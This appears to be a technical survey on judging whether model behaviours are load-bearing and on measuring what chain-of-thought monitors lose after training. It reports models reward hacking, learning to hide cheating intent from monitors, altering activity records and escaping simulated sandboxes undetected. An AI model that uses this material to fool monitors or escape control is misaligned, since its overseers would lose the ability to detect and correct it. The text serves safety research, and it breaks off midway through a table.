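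*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* found that the size and direction of steering's effect also varied between models. When Nayan and colleagues steered a Llama model towards "evaluation", harmful requests succeeded 7.5 points more often, and when they steered it towards "deployment", harmful requests succeeded 7.5 points less often. This is the opposite of what the Sonnet 4.5 result would suggest.

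Heidari and colleagues found little connection between what models represent about testing and what they write about it. Across six models, the correlation between the projection on the testing direction and a judge's score for remarks about testing never exceeded 0.19. But the judge gave at least 93.9% of responses a score of zero, which limits how high the correlation can be. If 5% of responses contain a remark, even a projection that ranked all of those responses above the rest would give a correlation of only about 0.38. In Qwen3-32B, the correlation reached 0.188 at the best layer, compared with 0.134 for a random direction, so there may be a modest connection that this measure can't show clearly. Steering along the testing direction produced more remarks in three of the four models tested, as expected.

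### Directions that mix several concepts

A steering direction computed from two groups of prompts captures everything that differs between them, including differences the developer didn't intend. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tested four contrasts from Claude model cards on Kimi K2.5. Only the contrast between fictional and real scenarios transferred, and steering with it changed the model's harmfulness as well as its evaluation awareness. If damping such a direction increases harmful behaviour, the drop in evaluation awareness may not be the cause.

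Another contrast, a nudge about evaluation, could raise or lower awareness but reduced harm at every strength. The level of awareness therefore can't fully explain the change in harm.

The identity of the tester may also matter. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* used 270 pairs of prompts to build a direction from human evaluation to automated grading. In two scenarios, steering towards automated grading made the model more misaligned and steering towards a human evaluator made it less so, but a third scenario did not show this pattern. One commenter suggested that the model associates the word "human" with honesty and cooperation, in which case the direction may have little to do with testing.

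If the developer can name the suspected second concept, they can build a direction u for it, also of length 1, and subtract the overlap:

new v = v − (v·u) × u

If v is (0.6, 0.8) and u is (1, 0), subtracting v's component along u leaves (0, 0.8), which the developer rescales to (0, 1). An effect that remains after this subtraction can't come from u, but one that disappears is ambiguous, because the overlap may have been a real part of the behaviour. Rebuilding v from differently worded prompts also helps, since an effect that depends on one particular wording probably comes from something other than the behaviour.

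A direction can also detect a situation well without controlling the behaviour of interest. In *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage*, a direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct detected whether a prompt was framed as a test with an AUROC of about 0.81, but it did not detect the deliberate underperformance the researcher was looking for. By contrast, in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Tim Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently during tests, then used steering to make it behave as it did in deployment.

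### Compensation after ablation

Internal components can be redundant, as reasoning steps can. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, hundreds of thousands of features each carried weak evidence of an injected concept. Removing the highest-ranked ones reduced detection only modestly, though the features were important as a group. Removing whole attention layers one at a time also had little effect, which the researchers suggest may be due to redundant circuits.

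The remaining parts of a model may also work differently after an ablation. After the researchers suppressed refusals in Gemma3-27B, some of the features that had carried evidence of an injection became less closely related to detection. They suggest that the altered model may have begun to use other sources of evidence. This explanation is tentative and based on correlations, but if it is right, an experiment on the altered model can't fully explain how the original one worked.

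A developer can look for compensation by ablating components separately and then together. Suppose accuracy is 80% with a control ablation, 79% without component A, 79% without component B and 68% without both. The separate loads are 1 point each and the joint load is 12, so each component can largely replace the other. As with a word ban, they should also check how much of the behaviour remains after each ablation.

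Intervening at a single layer can fail for a similar reason, because later layers may reconstruct what an earlier one lost. When Nayan and colleagues steered three models at one layer, the models' AUROC for recognising tests changed by at most 0.017. Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers changed its AUROC by up to 0.123. The models were different, so the number of layers may not explain the whole difference. Still, a null result at one layer is not enough to conclude that a behaviour isn't load-bearing.

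Ablation, like a sudden word ban, may overstate how much performance the model would lose through training, because training gives it time to strengthen another route to the answer. But training can also do damage that ablation misses, because it changes weights that other abilities use.

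## Checking what monitors would lose

A behaviour can be valuable to a monitor even if the model doesn't need it. For example, a remark in the model's reasoning can reveal a plan to cheat. Blocking, probing and ablation can all miss this value if the developer measures only the model's answers, so the developer needs to test the monitor separately.

### How much a monitor can learn from the reasoning

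Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, define the benefit of reading the reasoning as an "uplift":

uplift = accuracy of the best monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning − accuracy of the best monitor that reads only the prompt

Suppose a model cheats on 40% of tasks, and nothing in the prompts shows which ones. A monitor that sees only the prompts can be right at most 60% of the time, by labelling every run honest. If the model always states in its reasoning that it is cheating, a monitor that reads the reasoning is right 100% of the time, an uplift of 40 points. If training removes those statements and nothing else in the reasoning differs between cheating and honest runs, the uplift falls to zero.

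The researchers prove an upper limit on the uplift:

uplift ≤ √(2 × I)

Here I is the mutual information between the reasoning and the property of interest, given the prompt. It measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about whether the model cheated. If I is 0.02 nats (the unit of information when using natural logarithms), no monitor can gain more than 20 points from the reasoning, and if I is 0.005, no monitor can gain more than 10. If I is 0.5 or more, the limit is at least 100 points, so it rules nothing out.

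The same analysis shows why a test of the model's accuracy can't replace a test of the monitor. A model's reasoning may determine nearly everything about a program except whether it cheats. That reasoning is load-bearing for the answer but useless to a monitor looking for cheating. Conversely, a remark can reveal a decision without affecting it.

Real monitors fall short of the best possible one for two reasons. A monitor may predict the wrong output from the reasoning, or it may predict the right output but fail to classify it as cheating. So when a monitor's score falls after training, the text may still contain the information in a form that this monitor can't use.

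### Longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor

In evaluations from December 2025, OpenAI found that models became easier to monitor as they reasoned for longer. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning also did substantially better than one that saw only the actions and final answer. Developers therefore have a reason to hesitate before training a model to keep its reasoning short, even if a word ban or a cut-off has shown that accuracy would be maintained.

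OpenAI then tested whether a large model that thinks briefly is easier to monitor than a small one that thinks for longer. It trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, gave each the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and programming, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can work out more of the answer in its activations, where a text monitor can't detect it. Among models of similar ability, a smaller model at high effort was generally easier to monitor than a larger one at low effort.

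In an invented example, a large model at low effort solves 70% of a test set and its monitor scores 0.55. A smaller model at high effort solves 68% and its monitor scores 0.70, but it uses more compute per answer. OpenAI calls the extra compute or slight loss of ability from such a switch a "monitorability tax". Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on what the model does. Two points of accuracy may matter more than the higher monitor score in a translation tool, but less in an agent that can change a company's servers.

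OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model's results clearly didn't fit the pattern of the others, so the exact trade-off is uncertain. The ability tests also covered the same subjects as the training, so a small model might lose more on unfamiliar work.

Another of OpenAI's experiments gave the monitor more text without changing the original answer. After the model answered, the researchers asked it a follow-up question about the property being monitored, such as whether it had used a hint. Across four reasoning models, letting the monitor read the model's reasoning about this question generally improved the monitor's score, especially when the model had first reasoned at low effort. Showing the monitor only the model's reply to it helped less. A developer who shortens a model's reasoning might recover some of the lost information this way, but OpenAI describes these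 results as preliminary, and follow-up questions come too late to stop an action already taken.

### Whether length is the cause

If length itself helps monitors, penalising it should make them worse. Anwar and colleagues ran this experiment on GPT-OSS-120B, the model whose partial repair after compression is described above. For each question, the model wrote eight responses. If any was wrong, length didn't count. If all eight were right, each response lost points according to its length:

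penalty = (length − median length) ÷ (longest length − median length)

Responses at or below the median length lost nothing. With a median of 400 tokens and a maximum of 800, a 600-token response would lose half a point, and an 800-token response would lose the full point it earned for a correct answer.

After 200 training steps, the median length of the reasoning on GPQA Diamond had fallen from 681 tokens to 230. The judge's rating mentioned earlier, which is the geometric mean of scores out of 4 for completeness and readability, fell on all three tests, and so did accuracy:

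| Test | Judge's rating | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (hard science) | 3.794 → 3.480 | 50.4% → 44.3% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.869 → 3.628 | 77.9% → 58.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 3.958 → 3.872 | 78.6% → 75.5% |

Perfectly readable reasoning would get a rating of 3.46 if its completeness were 3 out of 4, so the reasoning lost some detail but not most of it. The 19-point drop in accuracy on competition mathematics is more striking. It is large, though Anwar and colleagues call it slight, and it suggests that much of the deleted reasoning helped the model solve problems as well as helping readers follow its work.

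The repaired model's rating in an appendix (3.465) is lower than the compressed model's rating before repair in the main text (3.480), so the two sets of ratings are probably not on the same scale. The experiment also had no control trained for correct answers without the length penalty. The length penalty is still the most likely cause of the drop in ratings, because they fell further between steps 100 and 200 as the reasoning got shorter, and because a later reward for length alone restored them about as well as training for informative reasoning did.

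But the judge only rated the text and did not try to catch the model doing anything. When the researchers measured detection, length mattered much less. On programming tasks, as described above, a control with equally long reasoning barely helped the monitor. They found the same with a customer-support model that had learned to deny product defects and hide its reasons. The monitor caught 39.5% of its false denials. Rewarding length tripled the average length of its reasoning from 124 to 374 tokens, and the monitor caught 38.8%. Rewarding informative reasoning left the average at 122 tokens, and the monitor caught 93.1%. The length result is a little uncertain because the researchers left out 216 of the 800 responses, which had run too long or never finished.

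Shorter reasoning can even be easier to monitor. In a test on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a monitor read part of a model's reasoning and predicted whether the reply would be safe. Training the model for informative reasoning cut the average length from 482 to 429 tokens and raised the monitor's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe replies, from 63.8% to 74.6%. In a control, rewarding length instead lowered balanced accuracy to 58.6%, but this is weak evidence about the effect of length because the model had a limit of 500 tokens and could add only 17.

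The information-theory study gives a stronger reason not to use length as a stand-in for monitorability. In its programming experiments, Anwar and colleagues found that the models that had learned to obscure what they were doing produced the longest reasoning, at both 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. A developer who tracked only the number of tokens would have rated these models the easiest to monitor.

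On another task, obscure reasoning was shorter. The same researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model to solve simple equations, rewarding it both for being right and for making a monitor predict that it would be wrong. The model left out steps, and its responses shrank from about 150 tokens to about 100. The monitor rejected almost all of its reasoning. The model's accuracy also fell, from nearly 100% to almost 60%, because it sometimes made mistakes in the steps it didn't write out, so those steps had been load-bearing for the model too.

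Longer reasoning therefore seems to help monitoring when a model is writing down more of what it does. Once training has given it an incentive to write something else, extra length may add nothing. A developer who wants shorter reasoning can't assume either way whether the change will make the monitor less effective.

### Penalising the statement instead of the cheating

Reasoning that openly plans to cheat is an obvious target for training. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested what happens when a developer penalises such reasoning. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks where it could earn the reward by exploiting the tests instead of solving the problem. A weaker model, GPT-4o, checked its reasoning for signs of cheating. For two common ways of cheating, GPT-4o caught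 95% of cases when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions.

The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, so that the model lost points for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. The model largely stopped stating this intention, but much of the cheating continued, and the monitor could no longer detect it from the reasoning. The model's test scores had not depended on these statements, but the monitor had mostly relied on them to detect cheating.

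Anwar and colleagues modelled one of their environments on this experiment, using a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each task came with two tests the model could see and one it couldn't. The model earned its reward by passing the visible tests, so a program written only for those two earned as much as a general solution. To make sure the model would try cheating, the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples. They then compared training on the task reward alone with training that also rewarded the model when a monitor judged its reasoning innocent.

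With the monitor's reward, cheating fell over roughly the first 400 of 1,500 training steps. Then the model learned to write reasoning that the monitor accepted, and the cheating came back. A developer who stopped at step 400 would probably have reported success. Replacing the monitor with a Llama model led to broadly the same result.

The judge's ratings of readability and completeness would not have revealed the problem. In both the programming experiment and a similar one on mathematics, the monitor was less accurate after training that also rewarded fooling it than after training on the task alone. Yet the average completeness rating was higher, at 1.67 out of 4 rather than 0.81 in programming and 3.27 rather than 2.13 in mathematics. Readability stayed close to 4 throughout. Some of the difference in completeness may reflect honest answers, since the reward for fooling the monitor slowed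 the spread of cheating. Still, reasoning can look clearer and more complete to a judge while making cheating harder for a monitor to detect, which is another reason to read the ratings from the length-penalty experiment cautiously.

The same study found that a model's reasoning can stop revealing its cheating even when training doesn't penalise the reasoning. This happened in the mathematics experiment and in one on translating theorems into a formal language, where the only reward was for the task. The models wrote plausible reasoning and then gave an answer that exploited a flaw in the scoring. A developer who avoids training on the reasoning should still check the monitor after training on the answers.

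What the reward favours seems to matter more than whether it involves a monitor. When the researchers rewarded the model for reasoning that helped the monitor judge correctly whether the model had cheated, cheating stayed low in the programming and mathematics experiments. This method needs reliable labels for which runs involved cheating, and Anwar and colleagues cite earlier work in which rewarding a monitor's accuracy gave only limited and inconsistent gains. Anwar and colleagues instead reward reasoning that is informative about the output, which needs no such labels.

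### Emotional expression and concealment

Distressed or frustrated language may also look useless, and a developer might want to remove it because users find it unpleasant. Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports directions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to concepts such as desperation and calm. It warns that training a model not to express such states might leave them in place and teach the model to conceal them, and that the concealment could spread to other matters.

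Part of the evidence comes from steering. Strengthening the direction for desperation during difficult programming tasks made the model cheat more often, but its text could stay composed and methodical. Weakening the direction for calm also increased cheating, and the text showed agitation. A monitor that screened for emotional language might have caught some of the cheats made with less calm, but would have missed many of those made with more desperation.

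The experiment shows that an internal state can change a model's behaviour without being visible in its text. It doesn't show that training away emotional language causes concealment, because the researchers changed the model's activations rather than its habits of expression. They also induced the state by steering, and a state that arises normally might be easier to see in the text.

One reply is that suppression often helps people. Someone who practises staying calm, or pushes away unwanted thoughts, may come to feel better as well as sound better. Training a model to write calmly might likewise reduce whatever drives it to cut corners, along with the outward signs of it, so the monitor would have less misbehaviour to catch.

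The comparison with people is weak evidence for either side, because nobody knows whether suppression works the same way in a language model. The reply also concerns whether the model benefits, which is a separate measurement from whether the monitor loses information. For example, a patient who stops mentioning pain may cope better with it, but the doctor no longer hears about a symptom.

The experiments on cheating suggest one reason why penalising emotional language might be less harmful. There, the model kept earning a reward for cheating and lost that reward only when it admitted to cheating, so it had an incentive to hide its intention. A penalty on distressed language doesn't necessarily come with a reward for anything the distress would have revealed. But if the same training run also rewards passing tests by any means, the two pressures could combine.

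A developer can check for concealment by measuring three things on the same tasks before and after training: the projection of the model's activations onto the desperation direction, the amount of emotional language, and the rate of cheating. If all three fall, the training has probably reduced the cause. If only the language falls, the state is still there and people reading the model's output have lost a sign of it. Training may change what a direction represents, so before comparing the projections, the developer should confirm that steering along the direction still has the expected effect.

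### How much control models have over their reasoning text

Monitors can best rely on a habit that the model can't easily drop. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, even when told to, and that their reasoning was generally easy to monitor. OpenAI tested this control by telling models how to write their reasoning and checking whether they complied.

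Anwar and colleagues ran some of these tests on GPT-OSS-120B, with nine kinds of instruction and 3,969 responses for each version of the model. The original model complied 3.2% of the time, compared with 9.1% after the length penalty had shortened its reasoning.

Some of that increase is automatic, because a short text has fewer chances to break a rule. Earlier measurements on other models suggest that compliance falls with length roughly as:

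compliance ∝ length^−0.368

Adjusting the compressed model's score to the original length of 681 tokens gives 9.05% × (681 ÷ 230)^−0.368 = 6.1%, still nearly twice the original rate. The exponent would have to be about −0.97 for length to explain the whole increase. The compressed model therefore seems to have gained some real control over its reasoning, although the adjustment relies on an average from other models. A developer who penalises length should test for increased control as well as lost detail, because a model with more control may be better able to leave things out of its reasoning later.

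Newer evidence is less reassuring about models in general. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines two indirect signs of how easy a model will be to monitor: how much it can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control that reasoning. Better pretraining and some architecture changes let models do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase their control over their reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

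A year earlier, OpenAI had found that monitorability changed little over two large reinforcement learning runs and rose in the early steps. The two results are compatible because the earlier one measured how much models revealed by default, while the later one measured whether they could reveal less. Anwar and colleagues say that Google's Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can withhold information when instructed.

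The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a similar trend in its tests of models before release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI warns that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than the team had expected.

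*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news desk 凤凰网科技, gives the main figures from AISI's tests of how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing out its working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved problems that would take about 6 minutes. A newer model may therefore not need written reasoning that an older one needed, so a developer who has shown that a habit is load-bearing in one model needs to repeat the test on its successor.

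Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they still had trouble doing so consistently over tens of thousands of words. The result applies only to models under explicit instruction, and AISI gives no estimate of how often models leave out such content in ordinary use.

In another test, AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The newest model AISI tested, code-named DERWENT, escaped undetected in 32% of its attempts. The monitor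 caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

The sandbox result shows that monitoring actions alone may be a poor substitute for monitoring reasoning. If training removes the signs in the reasoning, the developer is left with action-only monitoring, which recent models evade more often. The result doesn't measure what a monitor would lose if the reasoning became less informative, because this monitor never saw the reasoning.

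Models may also write differently if they know someone is reading. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored. Some agents had also tried to alter their activity records, but they reasoned about it openly, and the evaluation organisation METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misconduct that is hard to hide or requires a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Mills (2026) notes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer even as they get harder to monitor. A developer therefore can't take a lower rate of bad behaviour as evidence that monitoring still works.

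### A before-and-after monitor test

To test a monitor, the developer needs tasks where something other than the model's reasoning shows whether it misbehaved, such as hidden tests that a cheating program fails. Otherwise a change in the reasoning could alter both the monitor's verdicts and the labels used to check them. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says monitors should be able to detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. A monitor may stop detecting one of these while still detecting the others, so each needs its own set of tasks.

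The developer fixes the monitor, its prompt and its threshold for raising an alarm, then runs three models on the same tasks: the original, a version with the habit trained away, and a control with the same amount of unrelated training. The monitor judges every run twice, once with the reasoning and once with only the actions and final answer. Here are invented results for 1,000 programming tasks:

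| | Original | Control | Habit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating runs | 300 | 300 | 150 |
| Caught with the reasoning | 240 (80%) | 234 (78%) | 60 (40%) |
| Caught without the reasoning | 120 (40%) | 120 (40%) | 57 (38%) |
| Missed with the reasoning | 60 | 66 | 90 |
| False alarms with the reasoning | 35 of 700 | 35 of 700 | 34 of 850 |

The training halved the cheating, but 90 cheating runs escaped the monitor, compared with 66 with the control. The habit's load on the monitor's sensitivity is 78 − 40 = 38 points, with a standard error of about 5, and the g-mean² falls from 0.74 to 0.38. Reading the reasoning used to raise the monitor's sensitivity 38 points above what it could achieve from the actions, but now adds only 2.

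The monitor may be catching a smaller share of cheats only because training stopped the most blatant cheating and left the cases that were always hard to detect. The developer can check this on the tasks where both the control and the new model cheated. Suppose there are 120 of these, and the monitor catches 92 of the control's cheats and 47 of the new model's. The gap is still about 38 percentage points, so it isn't explained by the new model cheating on different tasks. The new model might be cheating more subtly on the same tasks, but then the monitor should also have done worse when it saw only the actions, and its performance there barely fell.

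If the new model reasons more briefly, the developer should also compare runs with similar amounts of reasoning. Suppose, among runs with 350 to 450 tokens of reasoning, the monitor catches 72% of the control's cheats and 41% of the new model's. Most of the loss remains, so longer reasoning alone probably wouldn't restore the monitor's catch rate. If the two figures had been nearly equal, letting the model reason for longer might have been enough.

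A stronger monitor can help show whether the information is gone or has only become harder to read. The developer can also use the new model as a monitor, because it may interpret its own reasoning better than another model does. If either one catches 75% of the cheats, the information is still there, and a better monitor may be an easier remedy than further training. If neither does better than the original monitor, the information is probably gone, though the new model may also fail to recognise or report its own cheating.

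Finally, the developer should repeat the runs with a notice in the prompt that a monitor will read the reasoning. Suppose the control's detection rate falls from 78% to 70% with the notice. If the product tells the model about its monitor, the developer should use 70% as the baseline and measure the new model with the same notice.

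## Running a small training trial with controls

Blocking or steering a behaviour at run time doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't establish what training will do. Training can remove a behaviour that these methods fail to shift, and it can also change behaviours that nobody targeted. Before a full training run, a developer can train the behaviour away on a small scale and measure what else changes.

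Google's Gemma 3 shows how far the two approaches can differ. When a user keeps telling the 27-billion-parameter version that its answer is wrong, it apologises, berates itself and sometimes starts writing in capital letters and sad faces. Shah, a fellow of the SPAR research programme, first tried to prevent this without training. After five or ten rejections, Shah rewrote all the model's earlier replies in calm language and kept rejecting its answers. Within five to seven turns, the model again expressed high frustration.

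In another test, the system prompt offered the model a command for deleting itself. By the twentieth turn, the model had used it in 49% of conversations about mathematics puzzles. Adding encouragement to each rejection cut that rate about fourfold, but in the conversations that lasted 20 turns, the model then showed more frustration than it did with neutral rejections. Shah compares this to a pressure cooker. A more mundane explanation is that a conversation ends when the model deletes itself, so encouragement may have kept the conversations with the most frustration going long enough to count in the average.

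Training later removed nearly all the frustration. The behaviour never went away in the run-time tests, so a developer with only those tests could not have measured how much else in the model depended on it.

Run-time tests can also understate side effects. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that fine-tuning models to sound warmer substantially raised their error rates. Asking for warmth in the system prompt had similar but smaller effects, which varied more between models and tasks.

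### The arms of the trial

The trial compares the original model (the baseline) with two trained copies. The target arm is trained to stop showing the behaviour. The placebo arm, a matched control, is trained on the same prompts with the same settings, but towards an unrelated preference. The load is the placebo arm's score minus the target arm's. The baseline's score minus the placebo arm's is the drop in score caused by the training itself.

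Each arm needs several training runs, because two runs that differ only in their random seed give different models. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, three runs of the same fine-tuning on a 4-billion-parameter model gave accuracies with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. With that much noise, the difference between one target run and one placebo run has a standard error of 2.3 points. A developer would need about ten runs per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point loss. Part of the variation probably comes from the test, which had only 200 questions, so a larger test should reduce the number of runs needed.

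The developer also needs to test whether the training removed the behaviour (a manipulation check), with a pass mark set in advance. If half the behaviour remains, unchanged accuracy is only weak evidence of what would happen if all of it were removed.

Some test tasks should look nothing like the training prompts, since losses can occur there too. For example, training on solvable mathematics problems made models answer unanswerable questions of other kinds. Finally, the developer should give every arm some further training of the kind the model will get next, then repeat the tests to check whether the behaviour comes back.

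A short trial may end before the real effect appears. In Anwar and colleagues' programming experiment, cheating fell for about 400 steps and then returned in a form the monitor missed. Saving copies of the model during training and testing them in order helps show whether the results have settled.

### Training distress out of Gemma

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) describe a case where removing an unwanted behaviour looked safe. They gave nine models tasks such as impossible number puzzles, factual questions and ordinary user requests, and rejected every answer for three to eight turns. Claude Sonnet 4 found the most negative remark in each response and scored it from 0 to 10 for frustration. A second judge agreed to within one point 78% of the time.

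By the eighth turn, more than 70% of the responses from Gemma 3 27B scored 5 or higher, which the researchers call high frustration. For models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families, the figure was below 1%. Frustration stayed flat when the user replied "Okay" or "Continue" on the same impossible puzzles, so the rejections mattered more than the failure to solve them.

Seeing its own earlier replies also made the model express more frustration. By the fifth turn, about 80% of its responses to the puzzles showed high frustration when it could see those replies, compared with about 14% when the researchers hid them but kept the rejections. This suggests that the conversation history adds to the frustration, although Shah argues that frustration isn't stored there. Shah rewrote the history only once, after which the model could build up a new one.

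To find out where the habit came from, Soligo and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions in the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. Base models don't reliably answer in a chat format, so they had each model continue a partial response. They took 20 frustrated responses from Gemma, cut each one short, and had Claude paraphrase it to sound less like Gemma. Each model then wrote 50 continuations of each text.

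The base models showed broadly similar levels of frustration, but instruction tuning raised it in Gemma and lowered it in Qwen and OLMo. When the starting text ended before any emotional language, high frustration appeared in 6% of continuations from the tuned Gemma, 2% from its base model and none from the tuned Qwen or OLMo. The gap between 6% and 2% is uncertain because there were only ten starting texts, but the direction was the same in the other settings. Qwen and OLMo also show that a model can be capable without this behaviour, which makes it more likely that the behaviour was not load-bearing in Gemma.

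### Why imitation failed and preferences worked

The researchers collected calm responses by adding reassurance to the prompts, such as telling the model that it doesn't take difficult puzzles personally. Even then, 10.5% of responses showed high frustration. They kept only conversations that scored 0 or 1 for frustration throughout, and removed the reassurance before training.

Supervised fine-tuning on 650 of these calm responses, mixed with 500 ordinary ones, did not reduce frustration. A second version, trained on responses in the style of an enthusiastic teacher, slightly increased it. Both versions also became wordier. On puzzles with emotional rejections, average reply length rose from 447 words to 836 after the first training and 1,074 after the second. Soligo and colleagues suggest that longer replies leave more room for emotional language. The scoring may add to the effect, because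 the judge looks for the most negative remark and a longer reply contains more remarks.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) worked much better. The researchers paired 280 frustrated responses with calm responses to the same puzzles and trained the model on each pair once, which took only 35 updates in batches of eight. High frustration fell from 35% of responses to 0.3%, averaged over all the tests. The training pairs contained only number puzzles, but frustration also fell on factual questions and ordinary requests. Average response length barely changed, at 433 words, so shorter replies can't explain the improvement.

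The pairs were milder than these results might suggest. Two thirds of the rejected responses scored only 3, and one "calm" response that scored 0 includes the words "I feel terrible". The contrast within each pair seems to have mattered more than how calm the preferred response was. The supervised runs also used a higher learning rate and twice as many passes through the data, so this isn't a clean comparison of methods.

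### What the tests of the calmer Gemma covered

A model could become calmer by giving up on hard problems sooner. Soligo and colleagues checked for this with competition mathematics, graduate-level science and difficult reasoning tasks, and found no drop in scores. Scores on tests of resisting common misconceptions and understanding emotions did not drop either.

They also tested whether the training had changed only the wording, reasoning that if it had, changing the model's last layers might be enough. DPO on layers 40 onwards had little effect, while DPO on layers 30 to 35 alone worked nearly as well as training every layer. This shows that the change has to happen before the final layers, but not that those earlier layers hold an emotional state, since they could instead determine the tone of the model's output.

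For a more direct measure, the researchers sorted about 1,200 tokens by emotion into six groups and calculated how strongly the activations at each layer favoured each group. They ran the original and the calmer model on the same frustrated conversations, so differences in the models' own writing could not affect the result. Just before the first emotional words, scores for negative emotions peaked at about 1.5 standard deviations above normal in the original model and 0.5 in the calmer one.

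This is some evidence against the worry that training merely teaches a model to hide its distress. But the measure tracks how strongly the model favours emotional words, which is very close to what the training penalised. It would miss a state that affected behaviour without making those words more likely. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that hidden emotions are hard to detect when the only ground truth is the sentiment of the text.

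The calmer model also couldn't reliably recover once a spiral had begun. The researchers took responses that scored 7 or higher, cut them off 200 tokens before the end and had the model continue. It still showed high frustration in 38% of the continuations, a lower rate than the original Gemma's and similar to the base model's. The training had mostly stopped the model from entering the state, but a long enough run of bad luck or a hostile user might still push it there.

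The abilities tested therefore don't seem to depend on the distress. But none of the benchmarks measures whether the calmer model still admits when it is stuck. A user who reads "I give up" learns not to trust the answer, so a developer repeating this trial should count how often each version presents a solution to an impossible puzzle as correct.

### What a placebo arm adds

Soligo and colleagues had no placebo arm. This hardly matters for their main effect, a drop from 35% to 0.3%, but a smaller experiment shows how much of an apparent success can come from training of any kind. The pseudonymous researcher ebt005 describes it in *gemma-2-9b-it DGS Phase-4 DPO adapter*. The experiment used an older and smaller Gemma, followed a plan fixed in advance, and tested whether training away distressed words would also remove other effects of hostile feedback, such as changes in how strongly the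 model favours its answer.

The model answered 600 multiple-choice science questions. After each of its 573 correct answers, it received a hostile message falsely claiming the answer was wrong. The researcher sampled about 3,500 replies and had Claude score them for distress. In the target arm, DPO trained the model to prefer the less distressed of two replies. In the placebo arm, DPO trained it to prefer whichever reply was at least 40 words shorter, regardless of tone. The placebo arm used 329 pairs and trained in 9.3 minutes on one GPU, so the compute required is little reason to leave it out.

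On new questions, the target arm removed 65.8% of the distressed language. The placebo arm, which was trained without any preference about distress, removed 34.2%. The target arm therefore produced 48% less distressed language than the placebo arm. Without a placebo arm, a developer would have attributed the entire 65.8% reduction to the preference for calm.

The manipulation check failed because the target arm removed less than the 80% of distressed language that the plan required, so the other results are only suggestive. The hostile message still changed the model's preference for its answer as much as it had before training, and the model lost no ability. Distressed language was the only one of six outcomes that the target arm changed more than the placebo did. Training may therefore have made the distressed language rarer without reducing the disturbance behind it. However, a third of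 that language remained, and there was little distress to remove in the first place. The sampled replies averaged 1.4 out of 10, and none scored above 4.

The pairs also had a confound. In 28% of the target pairs, only the preferred reply committed to an answer, so the training also rewarded committing. The same was true of 34% of the placebo pairs, so comparing the arms should cancel most of this effect.

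Training a model to prefer short replies isn't a very good placebo for training away distress, because shorter replies leave less room for distress, just as Soligo and colleagues' wordier models had more room for it. If length also affects accuracy, subtracting the placebo's result could hide evidence that distress is load-bearing or create false evidence that it is. It would be better to pair replies of similar length and train the model to prefer an irrelevant feature, such as a numbered list.

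The opposite of the target behaviour isn't a neutral control either. The researchers who trained models to be warm also trained two of the original models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. This is good evidence that fine-tuning itself did not cause the warm models' errors. But where coldness reduced errors, the difference in error rates between the warm and cold models would overstate the harm from warmth.

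### A loss that the usual benchmarks missed

Shah also used consistency training to teach Gemma 3 27B to stay calm. Shah took conversations in which the model had become frustrated, kept the user's rejections, and replaced the frustrated reply with a calm one, usually the model's own answer to the same question asked afresh. After one pass through 1,868 examples, the share of highly frustrated responses at the twentieth turn fell from 62% on one set of prompts and 89% on the other to zero on both. The model never deleted itself on the mathematics puzzles and did so in 1.6% of conversations on ordinary requests. It also refused 87% of a set of harmful requests, up from 49%.

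Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, compared this kind of training with a control fine-tuned only on ordinary instructions. They also tried to make the model adopt the views of people such as Hitler and Genghis Khan by adding biographical facts to the prompt, either before or after a question. The first two rows show how well the answers held up, from 0 to 100:

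| Test | Original | Control | Calm training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts before the question | 52.6 | 55.2 | 62.5 |
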